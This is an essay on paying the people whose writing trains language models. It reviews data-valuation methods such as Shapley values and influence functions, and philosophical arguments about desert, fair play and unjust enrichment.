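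The value also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns each push into a change in the parameters. Wang and colleagues' formula assumes the simplest rule, but developers mostly use more elaborate ones such as Adam, which rescales each push based on earlier ones. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) valued the same data under both rules by the slow method of retraining repeatedly. The two sets of values were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If that holds more widely, a document's value depends on how the model is trained.

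Ding and colleagues also adapted the single-run method to Adam. On the same 124-million-parameter model, training ran at 95% of normal speed, and the method's estimates matched the measured effects of single steps almost perfectly. Matching one step is a much easier test than predicting a whole run. Still, the values were good enough to sort data in bulk. When the researchers removed the lowest-valued tenth of 5,000 training sentences, a small model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% after random removals and 85.6% after removing the highest-valued tenth.

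### Do influence estimates find the right text?

Influence functions try to estimate the leave-one-out value from the finished model. They ask how the parameters would shift if one training text counted slightly less, and how that shift would affect a particular prediction. The influence of training text *z* on test text *z′* is

*g*(*z′*) · *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*)

where *g* is again the push from each text. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the model's average training error curves around its final parameters. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push from one text into the shift that would remain once the model had readjusted to all the others. *H* is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change would reduce the error, and language models rarely get there.

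In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates find the text that taught a model something. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only a model trained on the full text learned it, the removed sentences were probably the source. Among the ten sentences that the influence estimates ranked highest, up to 86% contained the pattern in the case of one grammatical pattern. For facts, the best result was 35%, and only 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

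Many of the other sentences were still relevant. On Wikipedia, with one of the better approximations, two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France. Part of the difficulty is that a fact rarely has a single source. Removing the sentences that linked the two halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned just one half, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on such facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%, although removing some names also made other questions easier by eliminating wrong answers. A payment system that relied on these rankings would often pay the wrong people, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation.

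*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested a faster method on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. The method learns how training on different overlapping subsets of the data would change the model's predictions, then uses those combined effects to estimate the effect of each text. On the largest model it took 9.9 hours on one high-end chip, compared with an estimated 116 hours for its strongest rival. But its estimates had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.18 with the reference results from subsets of the training data, the best of any method tested. The method also assumes that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects, which is false for two identical documents.

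These tests take a lot of computation, even on small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of processor time to retrain models and check its influence estimates. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark called DATE-LM, on which no single method did best across tasks such as selecting training data and tracing facts. Good results on small models are also weak evidence about models like DeepSeek's, which are a thousand times larger.

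### The choice of test

Even if a method could calculate the chosen value perfectly, someone would still have to choose the test behind *v*. If the programmer's post is the only one that explains the crash, it could have almost no value on a general test but account for nearly all the value on a test about that crash. Sun and colleagues value data separately for each of the model's outputs, which would let her share in the income from an answer about the crash.

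Even tests that sound interchangeable can rank the same data very differently. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) calculated Shapley values for eight small datasets using two common measures of a classifier's performance. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers, while the F1 score balances false alarms against missed cases. On one dataset the two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95. On a credit dataset the correlation was −0.47, so items that ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other. The Banzhaf value was more stable on most of the datasets, including the credit data, but less stable on one.

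The analyst must also decide what *v* should be for very small groups. Diehl and Wilson give the example of a statistical model with 100 input variables, which a standard method can't fit to fewer than 100 records. The analyst could use another method for those groups or treat them as worthless. The choice doesn't affect the final model but can change everyone's Shapley value. The problem is extreme for language models, since nobody would try to train one on a dozen forum posts. Leave-one-out avoids it by ignoring small groups, but brings back the problem with duplicates.

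Diehl and Wilson also show that someone acting in bad faith can, with little effort, search through the defensible options for one that favours chosen contributors. Even an honest analyst can't use the four axioms to decide which option to pick. The axioms make the division consistent once everyone has agreed on *v* and on who the contributors are, but they don't establish that a developer's choice of *v* was fair.

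### Copies, splits and noise

Under the Shapley value, a person can change her share of the credit without changing the information a model is trained on. Two people with identical documents get half the credit each. If one of them posts a second copy under another name, each of the three copies gets a third, so her share rises to two-thirds. Splitting a document can lower her share instead. If the document describes a fix and she divides her only copy into a diagnosis and a command that are useless separately, while the other person's copy stays whole, her two pieces get a third between them and the other person gets two-thirds.

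Copies are common on the web. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, cites studies in which 3–14% of the tokens in web-crawl collections had near-identical copies in other documents. Removing duplicates before training doesn't determine who should get the credit. If the surviving copy comes from a site that took the programmer's post without asking, a method that values documents will credit that site rather than the programmer.

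Random variation between training runs also makes one person's contribution hard to measure. Developers usually start training from random numbers and shuffle the data, so two models trained on the same material will differ slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that their scores typically differ by 0.1%. In the million-contributor example, that is a difference of 1, or 2,000 times what the last contributor adds. Averaging reduces noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so it would take about four million runs to bring the noise down to the size of her contribution. Methods that follow a single run avoid this problem by valuing data for the one model that the developer actually trained, but they do not show whether her data would have had the same value in another run.

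Negative values are also a problem. Sun and colleagues propose dividing a sum of money in proportion to Shapley values. Taken literally, this means anyone with a negative value would have to pay. If the developer set those payments to zero instead, it would have to reduce everyone else's to stay within the same budget. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, about one text in six had a negative value. Some of these were of poor quality, but others may simply have been unlike the test material. For example, a poem could get a negative value if the developer tested the model on computer code.

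### From documents to people

If the calculation treated all of one person's work as a single contribution, she couldn't gain anything by copying or splitting it. But this would require knowing who wrote what. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people who create works from the publishers and platforms that distribute them. Valuing Reddit's data as a whole doesn't show how much any one user added. Treating a platform's users as one contributor can also change the total. If different people posted the two identical documents, each document has a leave-one-out value of zero. But if both are on the same platform and no other site has the fix, the platform's leave-one-out value is 1.

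Even with a reliable value for every document, adding up the values of a person's documents would not always give the value of her data. If she posted the same fix on two sites, each post has a leave-one-out value of zero because the model could still learn the fix from the other. Her data as a whole has a value of 1, since the model would not have learned the fix without her. A single document, such as a forum thread, may also contain work by a dozen people.

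Wührl and colleagues describe attribution for language models as "still largely unsolved", partly because commercial developers don't disclose what they trained on. A contributor can't run these calculations herself because she doesn't have the rest of the training data. The single-run methods also require the developer to choose the test material before training, or at least to save copies of the model during it. So if a developer told the programmer that her post was worth a hundredth of a cent, she couldn't check the figure or find out what it would have been on a different test.

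## Do people deserve what their data is worth?

Suppose the programmer could confirm the developer's figure that her post added a hundredth of a cent to the value of the model. That alone wouldn't show that the developer owes her a hundredth of a cent. A farmer could measure how much each hour of sunshine adds to the harvest without owing anybody for the sun. The programmer also needs a moral premise to show that she is owed anything, and the most familiar one is that people deserve the value they add.

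### The case for value added

In *Defending the One Percent* (2013), the Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw imagined a society in which everyone earns the same income. Then an entrepreneur like Steve Jobs or J. K. Rowling brings out a new product, and everyone chooses to pay $100 for it. Every buyer is better off, and the entrepreneur is far richer than the rest. Mankiw defends such fortunes from what he calls a "just deserts" perspective. One argument for redistribution is that people would agree to insure each other against bad luck if they didn't know how lucky they would be. As PBS explains, Mankiw replies that the same reasoning would justify compulsory kidney donation. If people have a right to their own organs, he asks, don't they also have a right to the fruits of their labor?

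*Defending the One Percent?* (2014), a response in *The Harvard Review of Philosophy*, separates two claims in this defense. The first is that large contributions lead to high incomes, and the second is that they justify those incomes. The first is false for most contributors to AI training, who received nothing for what they contributed. The second, if true, applies to them too. People usually use it to defend founders and executives, but a forum user who wrote something useful can make the same appeal to the fruits of her labor.

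She may not gain much from this. Economists measure a worker's contribution by her marginal product, which is her leave-one-out value within the firm. That value is zero for someone whose post has a duplicate.

### Who made which part?

The economist Amartya Sen attacked the premise in 1982, in a dispute with Peter Bauer of the London School of Economics. Bauer had written that it was far from obvious why higher incomes for people who produce more should be unjust. Sen answered that when people produce things together, nobody can say who produced how much. Marginal product helps a manager decide where to use an extra worker or machine, but it doesn't show how much of the total each person produced. Sen described the belief that it does as a convenient fiction, "more convenient for some than for others," in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014).

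*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) gives an example that supports him. When two farmers lift a lump of hardened magma that neither could move alone, whoever arrives second gets all the credit, although both do the same work.

Sen also accused Bauer of treating ownership as if it were production. In their exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Bauer replied that production comes from using resources rather than owning them. Sen thought this missed the point, because the income still goes to the owner. Reddit, for example, gets $60 million a year from Google. Running the site is real work, but Reddit can sell the archive because it controls access to the posts, which its users wrote.

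Behrle, in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, thinks that Sen's main objection proves less than it seems to. If a worker's marginal product is one chair, she needn't have built any particular chair, but one chair may still be a fair measure of how much difference she made. Behrle's own objection is that the size of that difference is mostly due to other people. He relies on the principle, which many defenders of desert accept, that a person can deserve something on the basis of a fact only to the extent that the fact is about her.

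Behrle's example is a magic house that a hundred workers build together and that multiplies whatever they put inside by a hundred. Ninety-nine of the workers bring one bushel of wheat each, the last brings ten, and they end up with 10,900 bushels. The last worker's marginal product is 1,000 bushels and everyone else's is 100. But nearly all of her 1,000 comes from the house, and marginal product gives no one credit for building it, because the house would still have been built if any one worker had been absent. Behrle suggests giving the builders as a group about half the credit for what each person adds. If they shared that half equally, the last worker would get about 555 bushels and the others about 105 each, so she would get a little over five times as much as each of them instead of ten times.

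An engineer at an AI company resembles the last worker. A clever improvement to the training method may be worth millions of dollars, but only because the company can apply it to a vast amount of other people's writing. The writers provided that collection together, and no single writer's marginal product reflects the value of the whole. So the engineer's large marginal product is a poor argument for leaving the writers out.

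The same reasoning limits what the writers can claim, though. Behrle argues that in a modern economy, many separate groups could each reduce a given worker's marginal product to zero by stopping work. Without chips, electricity or other people's text, the programmer's post would be worth nothing to a model. Contributors can use Behrle's argument against a developer who claims to deserve nearly everything, but not to make the same claim themselves.

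### What prices measure

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, is harsher about marginal product in *On the Very Idea of a Just Wage*. He calls the belief that it measures a worker's contribution a "cockroach idea", the economist Paul Krugman's name for ideas that keep coming back however often people refute them. Heath thinks wages have little to do with desert. In his view, markets exist to direct labor and materials to where they are most useful, and prices do this by reflecting scarcity. As the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere (2019) explains, if workers with a certain skill become plentiful, employers can hire them cheaply for less valuable tasks, so they become less "productive" even though they are as skilled and diligent as before.

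Good novels are scarcer than forum posts, which helps explain why a publisher can get $5,000 for a book while a 300-word post earns nothing. But this doesn't show that the novelist deserves more. Likewise, the programmer can't argue that she deserves whatever her post would have sold for at auction.

Herzog, in *Just Wages in Which Markets?*, objects that Heath's account is too simple because real markets also reflect institutions, culture and power. She therefore would not dismiss people's sense that a wage is unjust as a misunderstanding of what prices are for. The Reddit deal supports her objection. Scarcity may explain why Google pays for the archive, but not why none of the money goes to the users, who had no contract with Google and no practical way to withhold what they had written.

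### Two rescue missions

Dividing the total among everyone who took part might show what each person deserves if market prices don't, but Parfit rejected this approach. He called it the share-of-the-total view, listed it first among the mistakes he identified in moral mathematics, and tested it with two rescue cases.

In the first, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. Five people are available. One of them, Ann, could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share is 20 lives. Since 20 is more than 10, the view implies that Ann should join the others. The ten people would then die needlessly, because the other four could have saved the miners without her.

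Parfit considered correcting Ann's share by subtracting whatever her joining takes from the others' shares. Without her, the other four would have saved 25 each, and with her they save 20 each, so she takes away 4 × 5 = 20. Her corrected share is 20 − 20 = 0, so she should save the ten.

In the second rescue, saving the hundred miners takes all four of the people available, but Ann could instead save 50 others by herself. Her share of the rescue would be 25 lives, and her joining would take nothing from the others' shares, so even the repaired view implies that she should save the 50. Fifty people would then live instead of a hundred. To fix this, Ann must also count what her joining adds to the others' shares. Those rise from 0 to 25 each, a gain of 75, which brings her total to 100. But the same is true of all four rescuers, so their totals add up to 400, although there are only a hundred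 miners.

Parfit concluded that this is no longer a way of sharing anything, and that Ann should do whatever results in the most lives saved. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, agrees that the numbers that matter are 110 against 100 in the first case and 100 against 50 in the second, and that dividing them by the size of the group adds no moral insight. Ann chooses correctly if she uses her leave-one-out values, which are 0 and 100.

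### Sempere and Ord

People who try to give to charity as effectively as possible often count their impact this way. In *Shapley values*, the researcher Nuño Sempere argues that they should use the Shapley value instead. Under leave-one-out, neither Newton nor Leibniz would get credit for calculus, because the other also invented it, just as neither of the two people who posted identical documents gets credit. Sempere also argues that donors who each maximize their own leave-one-out value can do less good in total than they could have done.

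Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The two small projects produce more good in total, 20 units rather than 15. But if Alice and Bob each count all the good that depends on their own gift, each counts 15 units for the large project and only 10 for a small one, so the large project looks better. If they use Shapley values instead, they split the credit for the large project and get 7.5 units each, so they choose the small ones.

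The philosopher Toby Ord replied that at least some of Parfit's objections also apply to the Shapley value, which he described as basically an improved version of the share-of-the-total view. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the large project. Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund her small project and produce 10. Her Shapley value would be 7.5 for the large project and 10 for the small one, so if she chose by Shapley value she would fund the small project and make the world worse, as in the second rescue mission. When the rescuers are interchangeable, their Shapley values on the platform are exactly the shares that Parfit rejected, 20 lives each for five people and 25 each for four.

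Ord suggested a compromise in which Alice treats choices that others have already made as fixed, and uses Shapley values only where their decisions are still open. Another participant objected that this was just the correct way to apply the Shapley value, which doesn't require Alice to pretend that Bob can take his money back. A third thought that large funders' decisions are rarely settled, because the funders keep adjusting to each other.

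Ord is right about the simple calculation, and Parfit's theory can also handle the case that Sempere started with. If Alice and Bob both fund the large project, each has done the best they could given the other's choice, but together they could have done better. Parfit held that people in this position should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade the others if they can. Alice and Bob can follow that advice without dividing the credit.

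### Dividing what already exists

Ann and Alice are deciding what to do next, but the programmer posted her fix years ago and the developer has already trained the model. Her case is about how to divide something that already exists, and a rule that is a bad guide to decisions like Ann's and Alice's may still divide it fairly.

Suppose the four people in the second rescue save the miners, and the mine's owner gives them $100,000 to share. By the reasoning that guided Ann correctly, each of them saved a hundred lives, so each could claim the whole sum. Parfit also described a third rescue, in which five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough. By the same reasoning, each of the five saved nobody, so none could claim anything. The Shapley value gives the four $25,000 each and the five $20,000 each, which most people would think fair.

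Behrle's paper helps explain why the two questions have different answers. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman uses the term "pie fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for an outcome, so that one person's share leaves less for the others. Each of the four rescuers can deserve full praise for saving a hundred people. But money is limited, so a rule for dividing it has to make the shares add up to the amount available.

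Replaceability also matters less once the act is done. In another of Parfit's examples, a person can save either J's life or K's arm, and knows that somebody else will save J if she doesn't. She should save the arm. Parfit proposed that saving J would not even "benefit" him in the sense that matters to her decision, though he admitted that this revises the word's ordinary meaning. But if she did save J, J would surely owe his thanks to her, not to the bystander who would otherwise have saved him.

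So Parfit's cases don't refute the Shapley value as a rule for payment. They don't establish it either, because any rule that treats the rescuers alike and pays out the whole sum gives the same result, including payment by the hour. The example also begins with a gift that the owner meant for the rescuers. The developer and the contributors disagree about whether the developer's revenue is like that gift, and no method of division can settle that disagreement.

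A payment rule also guides action once people know about it. If the mine's owner had promised the reward in advance, a fifth person would have had a $20,000 incentive to stand on the platform instead of saving the ten. A standing offer to pay for posts according to their Shapley value would likewise reward people for reposting existing material. Dividing a payment is most clearly separate from guiding action when people published their work before anyone expected AI developers to pay for it.

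### Are the axioms moral premises?

Someone who wants a fair division doesn't have to accept Shapley's rule, even though it is the only one that satisfies his four axioms and the axioms sound like principles of fairness. An axiom that is harmless in mathematics can still be a large moral assumption. Efficiency, for example, requires that nothing is left over. As a moral premise, it would mean that everything a model is worth should go to those who helped to make it.

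The axioms also don't specify who counts as a player. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the state's government is one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of the extra vaccinations. If the government is instead counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although it sent the same reminders. The shares of contributors to AI would also depend on who was counted. If they formed a single body and the model needed both them and the developer, they would get half. If the chip supplier, the power company and the investors were also counted as separate players, each of them indispensable, the contributors would get a fifth.

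Many of the people whose writing trained these models are dead. Behrle discusses David Alm's argument that living workers deserve less than the whole of what they produce, because earlier generations contributed to it too. Behrle answers that the dead may share responsibility for the output but have no claim to it, so they don't reduce what the living deserve. If Behrle is right, a fair division of the money would leave out the dead, even though the calculation of value would include their contributions.

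Another doubt concerns people who could have been replaced. Sempere considers a job that produces 100 units of good and that any of several idle applicants could do. With one applicant, the organization and the applicant get 50 each. With three applicants, the organization gets 75 and each applicant about 8.3. With seven, it gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8. (Sempere's figures for seven, 85.71 and 2.38, are those for six.) Only one applicant takes the job, yet all get the same credit, because symmetry gives equal credit to people who would add the same amount, whether or not they do the work. This is a very odd account of desert, since the person who does the work deserves something that the other applicants don't.

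An analyst can avoid this by counting only people who contributed. The programmer's share would then be the same even if someone else would have posted the fix that evening, though she would still have to split the credit with anyone who did post it. But replaceability also affects the shares of people who did contribute. Suppose any 99 of the hundred workers could have finished Behrle's magic house, and the wheat multiplies only if the house is finished. The worker with ten bushels then has a Shapley value of about 127 bushels, and the others have about 109 each. If any 50 could have finished it, she gets about 563 and they get about 104 each. Everyone did the same building work and brought the same wheat in both cases, so it is hard to see why she should deserve over four times as much in the second.

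Under the null player and symmetry axioms, effort also makes no difference to what a person gets. If the programmer spent a weekend finding her fix and another person typed out an identical one in two minutes, they get the same amount. If a filter discards her post, she gets nothing for the weekend's work. The economist Robert Solow, in a reply to Mankiw quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, objects that being born clever or beautiful can raise the market value of what a person produces without making her deserve more. He admits that measuring effort and luck separately may be impractical, but doesn't think this is a reason to confuse them.

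Heath thinks this line of argument goes wrong if people extend it to treat the capacity for hard work as luck too. Hard work would then deserve nothing either, which Heath says most people find morally offensive. If he is right, her weekend should count for something. But effort can't be all that counts, since someone who spends a month on a useless post hasn't earned more than someone who solves a real problem in an hour. Plausibly, effort increases what a person deserves for something useful, but a model's test score contains no information about effort.

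Intention matters less for deserving payment than for deserving praise. A plumber who dislikes her customers and works only for the money has still earned her fee, so the programmer's claim doesn't fail merely because she never meant to help a developer. But unlike the plumber, who agreed on a price with her customer, the programmer had no agreement with the developer.

Need is also different from desert, because being poor is not something a person did. If a billionaire and someone who can't pay the rent post equally useful answers, neither deserves more for the answer. Sen complained that Bauer would not consider any moral approach that went beyond production, and the same complaint would apply to a scheme that paid these two people equally only because their data was equally valuable.

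## What else could ground a claim to payment?

People can be owed money they don't deserve. The winner of a bet has a claim on the loser, however little she did to earn it. So even if the programmer can't show that she deserves what her post was worth, a developer might still owe her wages for her work, a fair return for the benefit it got from a scheme, or the gain it made at her expense. Or it might owe something to everybody, because it built its model on knowledge that earlier generations left.

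### Is posting a kind of work?

In 2013 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed that people should get paid for social media posts and other contributions to online culture. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl developed the idea in 2018. They compared the production of data to "women's work," which society also relied on and took for granted. Their argument works only if producing data is labor and a company that profits from people's labor owes them pay.

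Much of what contributors do doesn't look like labor. People usually think of labor as something that takes effort, meets a need and has priority over other activities. A nurse can miss a friend's wedding for a shift, but not for an argument on Reddit. The programmer's weekend of debugging may count as labor by this standard, but clicking a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't.

Defenders of the idea can reply that economics gives a better test than everyday speech. Labor differs from land and capital because most people who sell it are in a weak position. They have to work for somebody, an employer can usually manage without any one of them, and an employment contract lets the employer decide much of what they will do. People who supply data are in a similar position. They can hardly avoid being online, no large company would notice if one of them left, and the company can later use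 their data for purposes nobody mentioned. On this view, the negligible size of each contribution is part of the complaint, because it explains why no contributor could negotiate.

This is a good argument for giving contributors some of the protections that workers have, such as the data unions that Lanier and Weyl have called for, but a weaker one for back pay. An employer doesn't normally owe wages for work it never requested, and we can't tell from a contributor's weak bargaining position what they would have earned in a stronger one.

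### The price of writing it all again

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) put a figure on the unpaid work by estimating what it would cost to pay people to write the training text from scratch for each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

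Kandpal and Raffel chose both figures to keep the estimate low. At the writing speed they assumed, their own paper would have taken about two hours to write, and they admit it took considerably longer. Their method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

Even so, for every model in the study, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training, rising to 300 times as much for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the data with the annual revenue of ten organizations that train models. It was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them, including three for which it exceeded total revenue.

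At the same rates, one person would take about 55.6 hours to write 100,000 words and would get about $214 at $3.85 an hour. Someone who has posted a million words would get about $2,140, and the programmer would get 64 cents for her 300-word post. If her debugging took 16 hours, the same wage would add about $62, but the method counts only the words. The 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its newer model would cost about $53 billion at these rates.

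For someone who earns $3.85 an hour, $214 is more than a week's pay. So the amount of work a person contributes can matter to her even if it has almost no effect on the model. But that doesn't mean a developer owes her $214. A historian who writes a bestseller from letters in a public archive doesn't owe wages to the people who wrote them, even though she could never have afforded to commission the letters.

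Replacement cost doesn't measure what a developer saved, either. If text had cost $53 billion, DeepSeek would have bought much less of it and used each page more often. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that training on the same data four times did little harm to a model's quality. The ratio of data cost to training cost is also a poor guide to what contributors are owed, because it rises whenever a developer finds a cheaper way to train, even if the data stays the same.

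The study doesn't show that the training material is responsible for most of a model's value, or that what happens inside the companies is incidental by comparison, as Williams (2026) concludes in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*. When a product needs several inputs, each of them can be extremely expensive to replace. If people had to do the computer chips' arithmetic by hand for $3.85 an hour, that would cost vastly more than writing the text, so by the same reasoning the chips would be responsible for nearly all of the value and the writers for almost none.

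Kandpal and Raffel also discuss an objection to any payment for learning. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make his company's products much faster, and gets a promotion and a raise. He doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise, so it isn't obvious why an AI developer should owe the blogger anything when its model learns from the same post.

*Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, from the Prindle Institute, answers that a model's output is wholly determined by its input, whereas human learners are creative. That answer is less convincing now that models produce new results in mathematics. A better one is that the engineer belongs to the community he learned from. He may answer other people's questions or write a post of his own, and the blog post existed because people like him do such things. A developer that trains on everything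 and gives nothing back doesn't take part in the community in this way.

### Did developers take a free ride?

The principle of fair play makes this complaint more precise. In a 1955 passage that the libertarian writer Powell quotes, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict what they may do, those who have followed the rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. One of Powell's examples is a shared church meal, where anyone who plans to eat should bring something. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, finds the same idea in a 1916 article by C. D. Broad and credits the name "fair play" to John Rawls.

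Fair play doesn't require contributors to show how much difference they made. A guest who brings nothing to the church meal can't excuse himself by pointing out that there would have been enough food without any single dish.

Robert Nozick thought the principle demanded too much. Suppose 364 of your neighbors set up a public address system, and each spends one day a year playing records and entertaining the neighborhood. You have sometimes enjoyed it. Nozick said you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because otherwise people could put you in their debt by thrusting benefits on you. Rawls and Simmons limit the principle to benefits a person accepts. Roughly, she must have tried to get them, or taken them willingly while knowing where they came from and what burdens came with them.

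Developers easily meet this condition, because they built crawlers to collect the web and filters to select the best of it. Some companies also took pages from sites whose owners had asked them not to. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of web scrapes violate a site's robots.txt instructions. Macpherson works for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, and Tumadóttir for Creative Commons, which provides free licenses for sharing work.

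It is less clear that contributors were running a joint enterprise. Wikipedia's editors were, since they follow common rules and give up their time to maintain something everyone can use. The same is true of many open-source developers and of the people who answer questions on Stack Exchange. But people who post holiday photographs and rants, or click a chatbot's feedback button, aren't restricting themselves for the sake of a common project. Fair play therefore supports the claims of many volunteers but not of most casual posters.

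A developer could say that it did what nearly all Wikipedia readers do, which is read for free and contribute nothing. Macpherson and Tumadóttir's account of the web suggests a reply. They describe an old bargain in which creators and publishers supplied content, and platforms gave them acknowledgment and traffic in return. Search engines copied pages too, but they sent people to read them. A few of those readers might correct a mistake or become contributors themselves, and readers of commercial sites brought in advertising money. AI companies still take the content, but a chatbot that answers the question itself gives people less reason to visit the site. The number of visitors that sites receive for each page crawled has fallen sharply.

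News publishers have a similar complaint. Botero Arcila writes in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* that if chatbots can compete with the media while relying on millions of its articles, the chatbots' developers are free-riding on the publishers' investment.

Generative AI also makes some of these enterprises harder to run, whereas an ordinary free rider merely fails to help. As Williams explains, any such project needs people to check what others submit. Open-source maintainers must now handle large amounts of machine-written code, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable.

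Fair play requires a developer to do its part, but it might do so by giving credit, sending readers to the source or helping with running costs rather than by paying wages. The GNU General Public License, for example, which many open-source projects use, lets people build on a program but requires any version they release to carry the same license. Someone who wrote three Wikipedia articles in 2009 can reasonably complain if a developer profits from Wikipedia and does nothing to support it. It is harder to see why the developer should pay her, since she never expected payment from the encyclopedia's other users.

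### Large gains and trivial losses

Another complaint is that developers exploited contributors by taking unfair advantage of them. People can be exploited without being made worse off. A boatman who charges a stranded swimmer her life savings for a ride to shore exploits her, even though he leaves her better off than he found her. So a developer can't answer the complaint just by pointing out that the posts are still on the forum. But the boatman took advantage of a desperate need, and the programmer had no such need when she posted her fix. She would have to explain what else was unfair about how the developer treated her.

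The law of unjust enrichment may ground a claim to payment. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, explain that courts ask whether the defendant gained something, whether the gain was at the claimant's expense, and whether it was unjust. In their example, a doctor named Alice treats Bob, who has fainted in the street. Bob did nothing wrong and agreed to nothing, but he owes Alice the normal fee because she had no chance to negotiate and gave no sign that she was working for free. He owes the same fee whether the treatment fails or saves his life, because it is based on the price of the treatment rather than the value of his life.

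If AI training is like this, a court needn't work out how much each text improved a model. It would be enough that creators' work was available and that developers had an interest in using it. This would avoid most of the difficulties of valuing data.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan contrast Alice with a homeowner who installs security cameras. Her neighbors are safer too, but they owe her nothing because she knew they would benefit and installed the cameras without asking them to pay. The programmer seems more like the homeowner, because she posted her fix for her own reasons and a developer benefited later, whereas Alice was treating Bob. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan reply that people can't have waived payment for a use nobody had imagined when they published their work.

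That is a good reason to deny that the programmer agreed to anything. But unforeseen benefits don't usually create debts either. If the cameras also scared foxes away from a neighbor's chickens, the neighbor wouldn't owe anything for that. The reply is also weaker for recent work, since people who post in public today can expect developers to train on it, although expecting developers to take their work isn't the same as giving it to them.

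Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's approach would also leave the programmer with very little. The law presumes that a doctor expects a fee but that a passerby who gives Bob first aid is a volunteer. They would similarly let courts award payment to professional authors and reporters but more readily treat amateurs as having waived it, and they count the lower cost to developers as an advantage. But the passerby helped Bob, who keeps the benefit, while the programmer helped other people whose software kept crashing. Treating her help as a gift to the developer is like treating the pints of water given to Parfit's wounded men as a gift to the driver who sold them.

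*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) concentrates on the developer's gain rather than the contributor's loss. That gain includes the licensing costs the developer avoided and a head start in the market that remains even if it later deletes the files. But saving money by using what belongs to someone else does not always create a debt. A man who reads on a bench by the light from a neighbor's window saves electricity at no cost to her, and he owes her nothing. If he spends a week in her empty holiday house and leaves it spotless, that also costs her nothing, but he plausibly owes her something for the hotel bill he avoided.

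The difference is that he needed her permission to stay in the house. A developer's large gain and each contributor's trivial loss therefore don't settle whether the developer owes contributors anything. If the developer needed their permission, they have a complaint even if they lost nothing. Otherwise, adding up a million losses of nearly zero won't create one.

Even if the developer owes something, the amount is uncertain. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose that courts imagine the contract the parties would have made, at a price that allowed training to continue. That price might have been nothing if the programmer had bargained alone, with billions of other posts available, but it could have been billions of dollars if all the writers had bargained together. A court would need some other basis for choosing which of these negotiations to imagine.

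### When the model competes with its contributors

A contributor's loss is no longer trivial if she loses customers to a model. In *Consent and Compensation*, Pasquale and Sun (2024) point out that search engines led people to a work, whereas generative AI tends to provide a substitute for it. They warn that cheap AI content could drive the marginal value of creative workers' labor below what they need to live on.

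Competition alone doesn't wrong anyone, though. A student may take clients from the teacher who trained him. An illustrator might lose the same commissions to a model trained without her drawings, provided it was trained on enough of other people's. A translator who has never put a word online can also lose her job to a model. If society should compensate people for lost work, it should compensate the translator too, so the compensation wouldn't be payment for contributing.

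Competition does make it less plausible that contributors meant to give their work away. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think it highly unlikely that people would volunteer the knowledge required to replace them. Competition also strengthens the charge of exploitation, at least for a profession as a whole. Illustrators together supplied much of what allows a company to undercut them, even though no illustrator can show that her own drawings made the difference. A forum user who never earned money from her answers has no comparable complaint.

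### Who inherits the past?

In *Unjust Deserts* (2008), Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly argue that most of today's wealth rests on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, so the people who now receive that wealth have earned much less of it than they think. Language models are an unusually direct example, because developers train them on a written record of that inheritance.

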